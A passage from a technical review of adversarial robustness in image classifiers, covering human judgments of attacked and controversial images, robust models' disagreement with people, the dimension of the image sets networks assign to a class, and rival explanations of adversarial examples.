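| L2 distance | Judgments of attacked images | People correct, attacked images | 95% interval | People correct, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 40 | 85% | 72–95% | – |
| 5 | 19 | 63% | 42–84% | 50% |
| 8 | 19 | 37% | 16–58% | 44% |
| 12 | 23 | 9% | 0–22% | 8% |
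| 16 | 12 | 8% | 0–25% | 5% |

The pilot is very weak evidence. The 8% accuracy at the largest distance is one correct answer out of 12. People failed on most of the heavily altered pictures, but they failed about as often with random noise, so the result doesn't show an effect specific to the attack. Borji also calls the sample too small to separate the two conditions.

At the two largest distances, people chose "cannot tell" about 80% of the time. Under the definition by Tramèr and colleagues, an image that people can't assign to any class isn't an invariance error. The network had to output one of the ten classes, but its near-total confidence still clearly differs from people's responses.

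Borji mostly used other networks as stand-ins for people, but the pilot results are a reason for caution. At a distance of 16, a second network still classified 48.5% of the images correctly, while people classified 8% correctly.

The pilot also gives no direct evidence about robust models, because all its images came from the ordinary ResNet-18. Borji also attacked an adversarially trained network with 45% robust accuracy, and it kept the original label every time. But people didn't judge those images, which may have been easier to recognize. Gaziv and colleagues found that changing an image along a robust network's gradient towards a class often makes people see that class, and Borji's attack follows the gradient towards the original class. If the altered pictures of a dog still looked like a dog, the network's label was still correct.

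## Images on which robust models disagree, judged by people

A *controversial stimulus* is an image optimized so that two models confidently assign it to different classes. For example, one classifier may be confident that the image shows a 3 and another that it shows a 7. A person who reads a single digit there can agree with at most one of them. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) used such images to compare networks as models of human vision. Kriegeskorte points out in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* that both models may be wrong, because people may see nothing in the image.

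A search for controversial stimuli uses only the two models' answers, so unlike ordinary attacks, it doesn't have to assume that the human label stays the same. People judge the finished image once, so the image can be any distance from a photograph. But the search can't find errors that both models share.

### Digits and small photographs

For two models A and B and two classes a and b, Golan and colleagues scored each image x by

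$$c(x)=\min\{p_A(a\mid x),\;1-p_A(b\mid x),\;p_B(b\mid x),\;1-p_B(a\mid x)\},$$

where p_A(a | x) is the probability that model A gives to class a. The score is high only if A detects a and not b, while B detects b and not a. Starting from random noise, the search changed the pixels to raise this score, and an image counted as controversial if it reached 0.75.

Thirty people rated 100 ordinary digits and 720 controversial images for nine MNIST models. Another 60 people, split into two groups that saw different images, each rated 60 ordinary images and 420 controversial ones for seven CIFAR-10 models. Participants rated how likely each of the ten classes was to be present, so they could rate several classes highly or reject them all. A model's score is the correlation between its probabilities and a person's ratings, averaged over people. The table shows the scores for some of the models.

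| Dataset | Model | Correlation, controversial images | Correlation, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary network (small VGG) | 0.434 | 0.919 |
| MNIST | Adversarial training, L∞ 0.3 | 0.459 | 0.890 |
| MNIST | Adversarial training, L2 2 | 0.565 | 0.887 |
| MNIST | ABS, generative | 0.671 | 0.779 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary Wide-ResNet | 0.162 | 0.795 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary VGG-16, first trained on ImageNet | 0.166 | 0.894 |
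| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training, L∞ 8/255 | 0.340 | 0.696 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training, L2 1 | 0.337 | 0.622 |
| CIFAR-10 | JEM-20, partly generative | 0.351 | 0.827 |

On CIFAR-10, the robust networks' ratings of controversial images correlated with people's about twice as strongly as the ordinary networks' did. The robust networks were ResNet-50s and the ordinary ones were not, so architecture may explain some of the difference. On MNIST, L2 training helped, but L∞ training hardly helped. No model in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as the average ratings of the other participants did.

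ABS has a separate generative model for each digit and chooses the digit whose model best accounts for the image. It came first overall partly because nearly nine-tenths of the images in the experiment were controversial. It did worse than the ordinary networks on unaltered digits, and it disagreed with most of the new human labels in Tramèr and colleagues' L∞ tests.

JEM-20 allows a more controlled comparison because it has the same architecture as the Wide-ResNet in the table, but its training also rewards giving real images a high likelihood. Before classifying an image, it adjusts the image in 20 small steps to raise that likelihood. Its correlation with people on controversial images was more than double that of the Wide-ResNet, but not significantly different from those of the adversarially trained networks. It ranked first overall because it also did well on ordinary images. The ten-step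 version that Croce and Hein attacked had little robustness at L∞ 8/255, so a model can apparently predict these human judgments about as well as adversarially trained networks without being very robust.

People could not recognize many of the controversial images. Those designed to make two ordinary MNIST networks disagree usually looked like noise, even when one of the networks had learned to reject letters, scrambled digits and patches of photographs. Images made with the L2-trained MNIST network showed traces of digits, and the classes chosen by the robust CIFAR-10 networks were easier to recognize. But according to a later study by Reznik, Golan and colleagues, pairing two robust models still often produced unrecognizable images.

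Such pictures show that a model's confidence is misplaced, but they reveal little about where it divides one class from another. Training teaches a classifier to tell dogs from ships but not to reject pictures that show neither. The human ratings are also less reliable for these images, because some must be guesses. In pilot runs for CIFAR-10, some participants rated every class zero for all the artificial pictures, so Golan and colleagues told later participants that every image contained a hint of at least one class and offered a bonus for finding it.

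### Searching inside an image generator

In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues applied the method to ImageNet and restricted the search to images that somewhat resemble photographs. They used BigGAN, a *generative adversarial network* (GAN) that turns a list of numbers into a picture. It was trained to produce images that a second network could not tell from ImageNet photographs.

They tested four classifiers, all adversarially trained at L∞ 4/255. Two were convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two were transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). The search went as follows:

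1. Choose two classifiers and give each a different target class, such as "lion" for ConvNeXt-L and "container ship" for Swin-L.
2. Draw 22 candidate inputs for BigGAN at random. Each has 130 numbers, of which 128 vary the picture's content and two set the mixture of the target classes.
3. Generate the 22 pictures and run both classifiers on them.
4. Shift the random distribution towards the inputs that did best and return to step 2, for up to 500 rounds.

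The search minimized

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log f_1(A\mid x)-\log f_2(B\mid x),$$

where f₁(A | x) is the probability that the first classifier gives its target class A, out of all 1,000 classes, and f₂(B | x) is the same for the second classifier and its target B. If both probabilities are 0.9, the loss is 0.21. If one of them drops to 0.1, it rises to 2.41, so the search can't succeed by satisfying only one classifier. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking can't mislead it.

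The targets came from eight classes, four animals (a bird, a frog, a dog and a lion) and four vehicles (a ship, a garbage truck, a racing car and a military plane). These classes form 56 ordered pairs, and the four classifiers form six pairs. Reznik and colleagues ran the search eight times for each combination of class pair and classifier pair, 2,688 runs in all. For each combination, they kept the three images for which the smaller of the two target probabilities was highest, which gave 1,008 images. Disagreements were not hard to find, since the original runs supplied 991 of these images.

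An image qualified if each classifier gave its own target a higher probability than the other classifier's target. For the most controversial image of each combination, the probability of a classifier's own target averaged 99% when only the two targets were counted. A classifier could still give a third class a higher probability than either target.

Sixty online participants each judged 168 images, and every image received ten judgments. Participants chose between the two target classes with no time limit and marked each choice as certain, hesitating or guessing. The researchers had recruited 64 people and excluded four using fixed checks for careless answers.

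### How well anyone could predict the answers

People don't always agree, so even a perfect model of human vision would fail to predict some individual answers. The *noise ceiling* is the best score a model could reach given how much people agree. Reznik and colleagues estimated it by using people's majority choice to predict each person's answer. They used the majority of the other nine people who judged the image for the lower bound, and the majority of all ten, including the person whose answer they were predicting, for the upper bound.

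If seven people choose "lion" and three choose "container ship", both methods predict seven of the ten answers correctly. The methods differ only when people split five to five. Leaving out one person then gives a majority to the answer that person didn't choose, so the lower bound for that image is 0%, while the upper bound is 50%. Over all 1,008 images the bounds are 85.9% and 88.1%, a gap of 2.2 points, which implies that people split evenly on only about 4% of the images.

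The next table gives each classifier's robust accuracy under AutoAttack and its agreement with people on the 504 images designed to make it disagree with another model. The lower noise ceilings for these image sets ranged from 85.0% to 86.8%.

| Model | Robust accuracy | Agreement with people | Agreement weighted by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% | 0.102 |
| ViT-B | 49.7% | 48.6% | 0.021 |
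| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% | 0.148 |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% | 0.074 |

### Why the four models average 50%

Reznik and colleagues describe agreement with people as approximately at chance. The four scores average 50%, but they would do so however people answered. On every image, one model prefers the first class and its opponent prefers the second, so either answer matches one model and contradicts the other.

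The same constraint applies when people are unanimous or confident, because each answer still matched exactly one of the two models. The models agreed with people on 45.3% to 54.5% of the images that all ten people classified alike, and with 48.0% to 52.6% of the answers marked "certain". These figures are therefore not stronger evidence of a mismatch.

No model did better than the others. All four scored within two points of 50%, with margins of error of about four points. In direct comparisons between two models, the most uneven split was 57.9% to 42.1%, which was not statistically significant. If one model had matched people as well as the noise ceiling allows, it would have scored about 86%, and the other three would have averaged about 38%. Reznik and colleagues checked this with simulated participants whose choices followed one model, with enough randomness to reproduce the real noise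 ceiling. The model they followed scored between 85.5% and 87.9% on its own targeted images.

So none of these four models is a good model of human categorization in this part of image space, and none is clearly closer than the rest. The scores don't show how often the models disagree with people overall. Suppose each model disagreed with people on a different 1% of BigGAN's possible images. A search for images on which the models disagree with each other would find those images, and each model would still score about 50%.

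The last column of the table measures how closely a model's ranking of its answers by strength of preference matches a person's ranking by stated confidence, giving more weight to agreement on highly ranked images. A score of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 no relationship. The constraint above does not apply to this score, because two opposing models can both score above zero if each has stronger preferences on the images where people side with it. Both convolutional networks scored significantly above zero and the two transformers did not, though the differences between models were not significant. The models' strength of preference therefore carries a little information about human judgments, but all four scores were far below the noise ceiling.

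### Seventeen models outside the search

Models not used in the search give a cleaner measure of the gap, because nothing forces their average to 50%. Reznik and colleagues took the 24 highest-ranked ImageNet models on RobustBench as of February 2025, removed seven that were identical or closely related to models used in the search, and scored the other 17 on all 1,008 images.

| Prediction of one person's answer | Share correct |
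|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% |
| One of the 17 robust models, on average | 67.3% |
| The best of the 17 | 73.2% |
| One other person, on average | 81.3% |
| Majority of the nine other people | 85.9% |

The models were 14.0 points worse than another person at predicting an individual's answer (95% confidence interval 11.9 to 16.0). Agreement between two people is the right comparison for whether a model could pass as another participant. The 85.9% is a better target for a model of typical human vision, because a majority vote removes some of the randomness in individual answers. The models fall almost 19 points short of that target on average.

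The four original classifiers also did better when they were not the targets, matching people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images designed to divide two of the other three. Many of the errors the search found must therefore be specific to the model it targeted, as Feather and colleagues also inferred from metamers.

Two of the 17 models agreed with each other 67.2% of the time, about as often as a model agreed with a person. If the models departed from the human majority independently, they would agree on only about 60% of the images, according to a rough calculation from the other figures. The models therefore seem to share some errors, but they don't all classify these images in the same non-human way.

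More robust models were not closer to people. Among the 17, robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 38.8% to 61.4%. Reznik and colleagues correlated two measures of agreement with people against clean accuracy, accuracy under PGD and number of parameters. The six correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was significant. With 17 models, a correlation must reach about 0.48 to be significant even before correcting for multiple tests, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared 114 models on AutoAttack and 105 other benchmarks, many of which measure similarity to biological vision, and also found a weak overall relationship. Only some of those benchmarks, particularly ones that measure responses to texture or shape, predicted robustness well.

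The 14-point gap applies to images chosen because robust models disagree on them. It would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs or random pictures from BigGAN. The selection also favours people, since nobody searched for images on which participants disagree.

In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried such a search with handwritten digits. They adjusted copies of a classifier to predict individual participants' answers, then generated digits on which two people's copies disagreed. Eighteen people took part. The new images divided pairs of people between the two intended digits about 3 percentage points more often than general-purpose ambiguous digits did. When a pair split, each person chose the digit intended for them about 12 percentage points more often. The effects are small, but they came from only 500 initial answers per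 person. A stronger search against individual people might lower their agreement further, so some of the gap between models and people could come from searching harder for images that divide models than for images that divide people.

### Generated pictures and two buttons

All the ImageNet images came from one generator, which produces pictures of 128 × 128 pixels. Reznik and colleagues enlarged them to the classifiers' input size, so they lack the finest detail of a photograph. Every input also mixed the two target classes. The researchers inspected the pictures and found that all contained object-like forms, but some were hard to describe. The classifiers had trained on real photographs, so the generator's quirks might partly explain their errors. People coped with the same quirks, though, so the mismatch between the classifiers and people would remain.

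Networks also disagree about natural photographs. In *I Am Going MAD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) ran 11 ordinary ImageNet classifiers on 168,000 pictures from Flickr. For each pair of classifiers, they selected 30 pictures on which both were at least 80% confident and gave very different answers, such as "fountain" and "church". Five graduate students then judged separately whether each picture contained each of the two objects. Exactly one of the two classifiers was right on 53.5% of the pictures, both were right on 32.9%, and neither was right on 13.6%.

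Making people choose between two labels would have misrepresented nearly half of those pictures. Someone who sees a lion-like shape on something like a deck has to press "lion" or "container ship", even if both seem present or neither does. The noise ceiling can't reveal this problem, because ten people may all press "container ship" for a grey box that none of them would have called a ship unprompted. Dujmović and colleagues found a similar weakness in the fooling-image experiments.

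Wei and colleagues used a diffusion model to keep their images close to real handwriting, and let people choose any of the ten digits. For about 80% of the images, at least four-fifths of the answers went to one or both of the intended digits. A generator can therefore produce controversial images that people recognize without a forced choice, although digits are a much easier case than ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Reznik and colleagues' images need a similar test with a longer list of classes and a "none of these" button.

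Photographs on which models disagree can also separate better models from worse ones. Wang and colleagues' ranking of the 11 classifiers on such photographs correlated at 0.89 with the ranking by ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Choosing images on which models disagree therefore does not inevitably produce a near-tie like the one among the four robust models.

### The missing ordinary networks

Reznik and colleagues report no scores for ordinary networks on the 1,008 images, so their results show that robust models differ from people, but not whether adversarial training made the difference larger or smaller. The CIFAR-10 experiment suggests that adversarial training reduced the difference, since the networks trained that way predicted people's ratings of controversial images much better than ordinary networks did. That experiment used different images and older models, so the result may not hold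 for ImageNet. Reznik and colleagues have released the images and the participants' answers, so anyone could score an ordinary Swin-L or ConvNeXt-L without recruiting more people.

A fair version of that test would also need new images, because the existing ones were chosen to make robust models disagree. That search did not target ordinary networks, so an ordinary network would have the same advantage as the 17. Searching for images on which an ordinary network and a robust one of the same design disagree would show directly which network people agree with more.

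All 21 robust models were also trained for the same threat model, L∞ 4/255. Golan and colleagues found that L2 training was clearly better than L∞ training on digits but no better on CIFAR-10, so their results don't consistently indicate what a different norm would do. Gaziv and colleagues found that networks trained against L2 perturbations were better at steering what people saw, which is a reason to include them in a larger comparison.

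### Boundaries beyond the trained budget

A model can meet its robustness target and still disagree with people about these pictures, because adversarial training constrains its predictions only near the training photographs. Two ImageNet photographs, such as one of a lion and one of a ship, are typically 130 apart in L2 distance. The leaderboard's perturbation budget covers at most about 6 units from either end of the straight line between them.

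Suppose one model labels images "lion" for the first 40 units and "ship" after that, while another switches at 90. Both are perfectly robust around the two photographs, and every image from 40 to 90 is controversial. If people switch at 65, the first model matches them from 65 to 90 and the second from 40 to 65. Each agrees with people on half of the controversial images, as the four ImageNet classifiers did. A stronger attack within the budget would not change either model's score, and further training at that budget would not push either boundary towards 65.

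Reznik and colleagues suggest that generative training might provide such a reason, because a model that learns what lions and ships look like also learns something about the images in between. JEM-20's results on CIFAR-10 and the error patterns of text-to-image classifiers are encouraging, but nobody has yet tested generative classifiers on controversial ImageNet pictures like these.

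## The range of images that robust models accept as a class

The search for controversial ImageNet pictures stayed close to images that resemble photographs. Most possible images look like static, and a classifier assigns those a class too. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to each class. They argue that a network classifies far more images as cats, for example, than people would, and that this is why adversarial perturbations exist. If images that the network classifies as cats are nearly everywhere in that space, every photograph of a dog has one close by.

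### Sampling a perceptual manifold

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's *perceptual manifold* for a class as the set of all images that the network assigns to the class with high confidence. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 values per image and a confidence threshold of 0.9, this is

$$M_c=\{x\in[0,1]^{3072} : p_c(x)>0.9\},$$

where p_c(x) is the probability that the network gives to class c. Nobody can list the members of such a set, so the researchers sampled it with a search much like PGD, but without a perturbation budget. It starts from pure noise, with every value chosen at random between 0 and 1, and raises log p_c in small steps until the network's confidence reaches the threshold. The search was harder on robust networks and sometimes needed extra noise or momentum. For the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, it failed on one class, horses.

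Researchers already knew about fooling images, the meaningless patterns that Zhou and Firestone showed people. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) presented some that networks labelled with 99.99% confidence. Salvatore and colleagues added to this work by collecting up to a million such images for a class and measuring how they are spread out.

### Two estimates of dimension

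The dimension of a set is roughly the number of independent ways in which its members can vary. The first estimate, the *participation ratio*, comes from the covariance matrix of the samples. The eigenvalues of this matrix, λ₁ to λ_D, are the variances along D perpendicular directions, and

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

If the three eigenvalues are 4, 4 and 4, the ratio is 144/48, or 3, because the samples vary equally in all three directions. If they are 10, 1 and 1, the ratio is 144/102, or about 1.4, because most of the variation lies along one direction.

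The second estimate divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. In a d-dimensional set, the number of samples within a distance r grows as r to the power d. In high dimensions, a slightly larger radius therefore includes many more samples, and the second neighbour is hardly farther away than the first. The median ratio is 2^(1/d), which is 2 in one dimension and 1.035 in 20.

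This second estimate gives a lower bound when the dimension is high. The growth rule holds only while the sphere around a sample stays inside the set. Densely filling a high-dimensional set would take exponentially many samples, so even the nearest neighbours are far apart and the sphere reaches past the set's edges. The count then grows more slowly than the rule predicts, as it would in a set with fewer dimensions. For the networks, the estimate was still rising at a million samples.

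### From 3,060 dimensions to 250

The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, about 250 for the most robust networks, and about 10 for natural images of one class. The nearest-neighbour estimates were about 150 for the most robust networks and 24 for natural images. Across 18 networks, the average dimension fell as robust accuracy rose.

The pattern was similar for larger images. Photographs from one ImageNet class had a participation ratio of about 20, while an ordinary ResNet-50 had one of more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528. Among robust ImageNet networks, the ratio again fell as robust accuracy rose. Salvatore and colleagues also tested CLIP, using text descriptions as classes. The images it confidently matched to "a photo of a bedroom" looked like noise, as did those it matched to a string of random letters.

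Some samples from the most robust CIFAR-10 networks looked like the class they were meant to show. The table gives examples from four networks.

| Robust accuracy of the network | Participation ratios of individual classes | Recognizable samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Near the maximum | None |
| 43.2% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | None |
| 60.0% | 289 (horse), 307 (dog) | Horse, dog |
| 71.1% | 80 (deer), 133 (dog), 140 (horse) | Deer, dog, horse |

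The researchers judged these pictures by eye and had no human raters. On ImageNet, the best samples showed only textures and parts of objects.

Even the robust networks' samples do not vary in the same ways as photographs. Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions of variation in the two sets and found that they overlapped hardly more than random directions would. Natural images have much more power at low spatial frequencies than at high ones. The robust networks' samples came closer to this pattern without matching it, while the ordinary networks' samples had equal power at all frequencies, like white noise.

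### The ellipsoid model

Salvatore and colleagues use a simple geometric model to explain why a high dimension should make a network easy to attack. They treat the perceptual manifold as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions, centred at a random point. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{distance}^2]\approx\frac{D-d}{6}+\left(\max\left\{0,\sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}}-R\right\}\right)^2,$$

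where R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes, a measure of its size.

The 6 appears because a value drawn at random between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the difference between two such values has a variance of 1/6. The first term covers the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no width, so moving along the ellipsoid can't reduce the distance in them. The second term covers the other d directions, in which the image only has to reach the ellipsoid's edge.

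Here is what the formula gives for CIFAR-10, where D is 3,072:

| Dimension d | R = 0 (a single point) | R = 10 | R = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | 510 | 510 |
| 250 | 512 | 470 | 470 |
| 3,072 | 512 | 159 | 7 |

A set with few dimensions is always far from a random image, at a squared distance of about 500. A full-dimensional set is close only if it is also large. A tiny ball with all 3,072 dimensions is as far away as a single point.

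As predicted, the squared distance from the starting noise to the final image fell as dimension rose, from about 600 for the classes with the lowest dimension towards zero. These distances are upper bounds, since the search may not take the shortest route. Starting from photographs of other classes instead of noise gave slightly smaller distances and a similar ordering of the networks.

But the model doesn't explain why the most robust networks still fail. Reducing the dimension from 250 to 10 would raise the squared distance only from 470 to 510, an increase of about 4% in the distance itself. The robust networks' classes are already far away on average. A squared distance of 600 is an L2 length of 24.5, about 14 times the longest change that the CIFAR-10 leaderboard allows, yet attacks within that limit still make the best network misclassify a fifth of the images it otherwise gets right.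 An attacker only has to cross the nearest decision boundary, not make the network 90% confident in a chosen class, and for some photographs that boundary is much closer than the average distance suggests.

### Dimension and volume

Salvatore and colleagues call the mismatch between networks and people *exponential misalignment*, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They conclude that networks accept exponentially many images that people would reject. But they measured dimension, and volume also depends on size. A cube with sides of length 0.9 has as many dimensions as the whole space of CIFAR-10 images, but it fills about 10⁻¹⁴¹ of that space's volume.

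A set can also come close to every image without having much volume, as a web of thin threads can pass near every point in a room. An adversarial perturbation exists whenever a wrongly classified image is nearby. A network may well assign an enormous volume to each class, but these dimension estimates don't establish that it does.

### What the starting noise contributes

For ordinary networks, the estimated dimension largely reflects the noise the search started from. Because pure noise varies equally in every direction, N samples of it have a participation ratio of about D/(1 + D/N), which is 3,063 for a million CIFAR-10-sized images and about 131,000 for a million ImageNet-sized ones. These are almost exactly the values reported for ordinary networks. The variances are also similar, clustering around 0.1 for the ordinary networks' samples and all equal to 1/12, or 0.083, for the starting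 noise.

An ordinary network becomes confident after only a small change to the image, so the search stops close to where it started and the samples are still nearly pure noise. People, unlike the network, wouldn't see a truck in slightly altered static. But in that case the participation ratio mainly reflects the starting images and is a poor measure of the shape of the set the network accepts as a class.

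Starting the search from a different image should therefore give a different estimate of the dimension. A critic of the paper who started from a uniform colour reported a participation ratio of about 3 and a nearest-neighbour estimate of about 13. The two starting points lead to different parts of the set of images that a network accepts, and neither figure is the true dimension of that set.

Better starting images also give more recognizable results. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used much the same search on a robust ResNet-50, but started from random images with the same mean and covariance as photographs of the target class and limited how far the search could move. The results were varied and fairly realistic, although the classifier was only 45% accurate on ImageNet. BigGAN's pictures were still closer to real photographs,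 with an FID of 7.4 compared with 36.0 for the classifier's. Gaziv and colleagues started from noise, using a network trained against L2 perturbations, and still got pictures that people usually assigned to the intended category.

The confidence threshold, which was 0.8 in the ImageNet experiments, also affects the comparison. Ordinary networks are often at least 85% confident about photographs they classify correctly, but robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident. The threshold therefore excludes many photographs that a robust network classifies correctly and selects a more extreme subset of the images it accepts. Basing each network's threshold on its usual confidence on photographs would make the comparison fairer.

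### What people would accept as a class

The 10-dimension figure for people comes from CIFAR-10 photographs. People also recognize cats in drawings, silhouettes and odd colours, and through heavy noise, so the set of images they would call a cat is much larger than any collection of photographs. The comparison also samples the two sets differently. If researchers sampled the network's set by choosing photographs that it classifies as cats with high confidence, the set's participation ratio would be close to that of the photographs.

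Strictly speaking, the set of images that people see as a cat has all 3,072 dimensions, since people still see a cat after a faint change in any direction. The set that a perfectly robust network accepts must too. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) point out in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that such a network must classify correctly everywhere within a distance ε of the natural images. Even if those images form a low-dimensional sheet, the region around the sheet has the full dimension of the space.

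The participation ratio has the advantage that it is mostly unaffected by such faint variation. If images vary strongly in ten directions, with a variance of 20 in each, and noise of about 8/255 adds a variance of 0.001 in each of the other 3,062, the ratio rises only from 10 to 10.3. Tolerance of faint noise therefore can't account for the robust networks' figure of 250, but tolerance of stronger noise might. When the critic who tried uniform colours also surrounded a recognizable object with heavy noise, both estimates rose to about 250. A proper estimate for people would need human judgments of a wide range of drawings, altered photographs and noisy pictures.

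An earlier paper's much higher figure for photographs isn't a good reason to reject the figure of 10. *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) lists a participation ratio of about 260 for single CIFAR-10 classes, which would put natural images level with the most robust networks. But the same paper finds that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance, and in that case the standard formula can't give more than 121, so the figure of 260 must come from a different calculation or different data.

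### Cause or effect

The 2022 paper, by Fort and Ganguli's group, also found the opposite relationship between dimension and robustness, using a different estimate of dimension. The group took a random flat slice of image space through a photograph of another class and searched within that slice for an image that the network would assign to the target class. If slices need only a few dimensions to reach the class reliably, the class must have nearly all the dimensions of the space. By this measure too, ordinary networks' classes had more than 3,000 dimensions, but networks with higher-dimensional classes were more accurate under random noise and the corruptions of CIFAR-10-C.

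The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the networks in the earlier comparison were WideResNets without adversarial training, and Fort and colleagues tested them on noise and blur rather than attacks. Their estimate also depends on how wide a class region looks from the starting photograph, so it reflects the region's size as well as its dimension. Still, a low dimension evidently doesn't accompany every kind of robustness. Averaging the predictions of several networks lowered the dimension and improved accuracy, while making a network wider raised both dimension and accuracy.

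It is unclear whether lower dimension causes adversarial robustness or results from it. Adversarial training makes a network's confidence change more slowly as the image changes. A search that starts from noise then has to change the image more to reach 90% confidence, which leaves more structure in it. The resulting samples look less like noise and have a lower participation ratio. Lower dimension could therefore be a side effect of robust training.

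The trend appeared even though nobody had trained any of the 18 networks to have low-dimensional classes. Salvatore and colleagues see this as support for their hypothesis, but it also means that they have only a correlation. A direct test would be to train networks to reject noise and other meaningless images, without adversarial training, and check whether their robust accuracy rises as the dimension of their classes falls.

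### Other explanations of adversarial perturbations

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the near-linearity of networks. Salvatore and colleagues object that attacks with many small steps work better than attacks with one big step, which suggests that networks are strongly nonlinear even over short distances.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, located the cause in the data. They call a feature f *useful* if it correlates with the correct label y, which is +1 or −1 in their two-class setting. It is *robustly* useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation within the budget:

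$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A *non-robust feature* meets the first condition but not the second. People don't notice such features, but training a network only for accuracy rewards it for using them.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, a typical image looked like a dog but was labelled "ship". A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that help identify classes in ordinary photographs.

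Some adversarial perturbations work differently. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) compared standard attacks with attacks designed not to transfer to other copies of the same network. They then randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the attacked images. Images from the standard attack kept the attacker's label 95% of the time, while those from the non-transferable attack kept it 4% of the time and returned to their original class 86% of the time. Crawford and colleagues treat the non-transferable perturbations as blind spots of one network. Adversarial training protected against both these and changes to non-robust features.

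They also repeated a second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who had found that ordinary training on images stripped of non-robust features produces some robustness. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, a network trained this way had a robust accuracy of 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. Removing non-robust features from the data is evidently much harder than training a network to resist attacks that exploit them.

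Other theories blame high-dimensional space itself. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved for a simple artificial dataset that even a small error rate puts most points close to an error. A later theorem applies to any classifier. If a class covers less than half of image space according to the classifier, the chance that an image from that class is misclassified or has an adversarial version within an L2 distance ε is at least

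$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

where U is the greatest density of the class's images. If the images were spread evenly over the whole space, U would be 1, and an ε of 2 would make an adversarial version almost certain.

Real images are much less spread out than that. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, enclosed the images of each class in a box and estimated the box's volume. For photographs of seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, the average volume implies that U is at least about e²⁴⁵⁸. The theorem then gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 28, which is enough to turn a mid-grey image completely black, so it does not show that adversarial perturbations are inevitable.

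By one measure, attacks got easier at higher resolution. For an adversarially trained EfficientNet, the root-mean-square change needed to fool it on 90% of the seed images fell from 6.6/255 at 64 × 64 pixels to 1.2/255 at 400 × 400. But the larger images have 39 times as many values, and the total L2 length of the change rose only slightly, from 2.9 to 3.2. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the geometry of the data or the design of the networks is responsible.

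A related theory attributes adversarial vulnerability to the gap between the low dimension of natural images and the high dimension of the pixel space that contains them. Ordinary training does not constrain how a network behaves in directions in which photographs never vary. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, proved for two-layer networks that a larger gap makes the network easier to attack in those directions without affecting its accuracy on natural data. Salvatore and colleagues' similar account concerns the dimension of the set of images that the network accepts as a class. Training can change that dimension, but not the size of the image or the dimension of the data.

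The newest rival explanation attributes vulnerability to overlap among a network's internal features. Networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called *superposition*, so the features overlap and an attacker can nudge many of them at once to change one. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, controlled the overlap in small artificial networks by changing how rarely each feature occurs, and found that vulnerability generally rose with the overlap. The perceptual-manifold account still lacks this kind of intervention, although this one was done only in toy networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) extends the evidence to vision transformers and concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. According to the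 review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), adversarial training also lowers an indirect measure of superposition, as it does the participation ratio.
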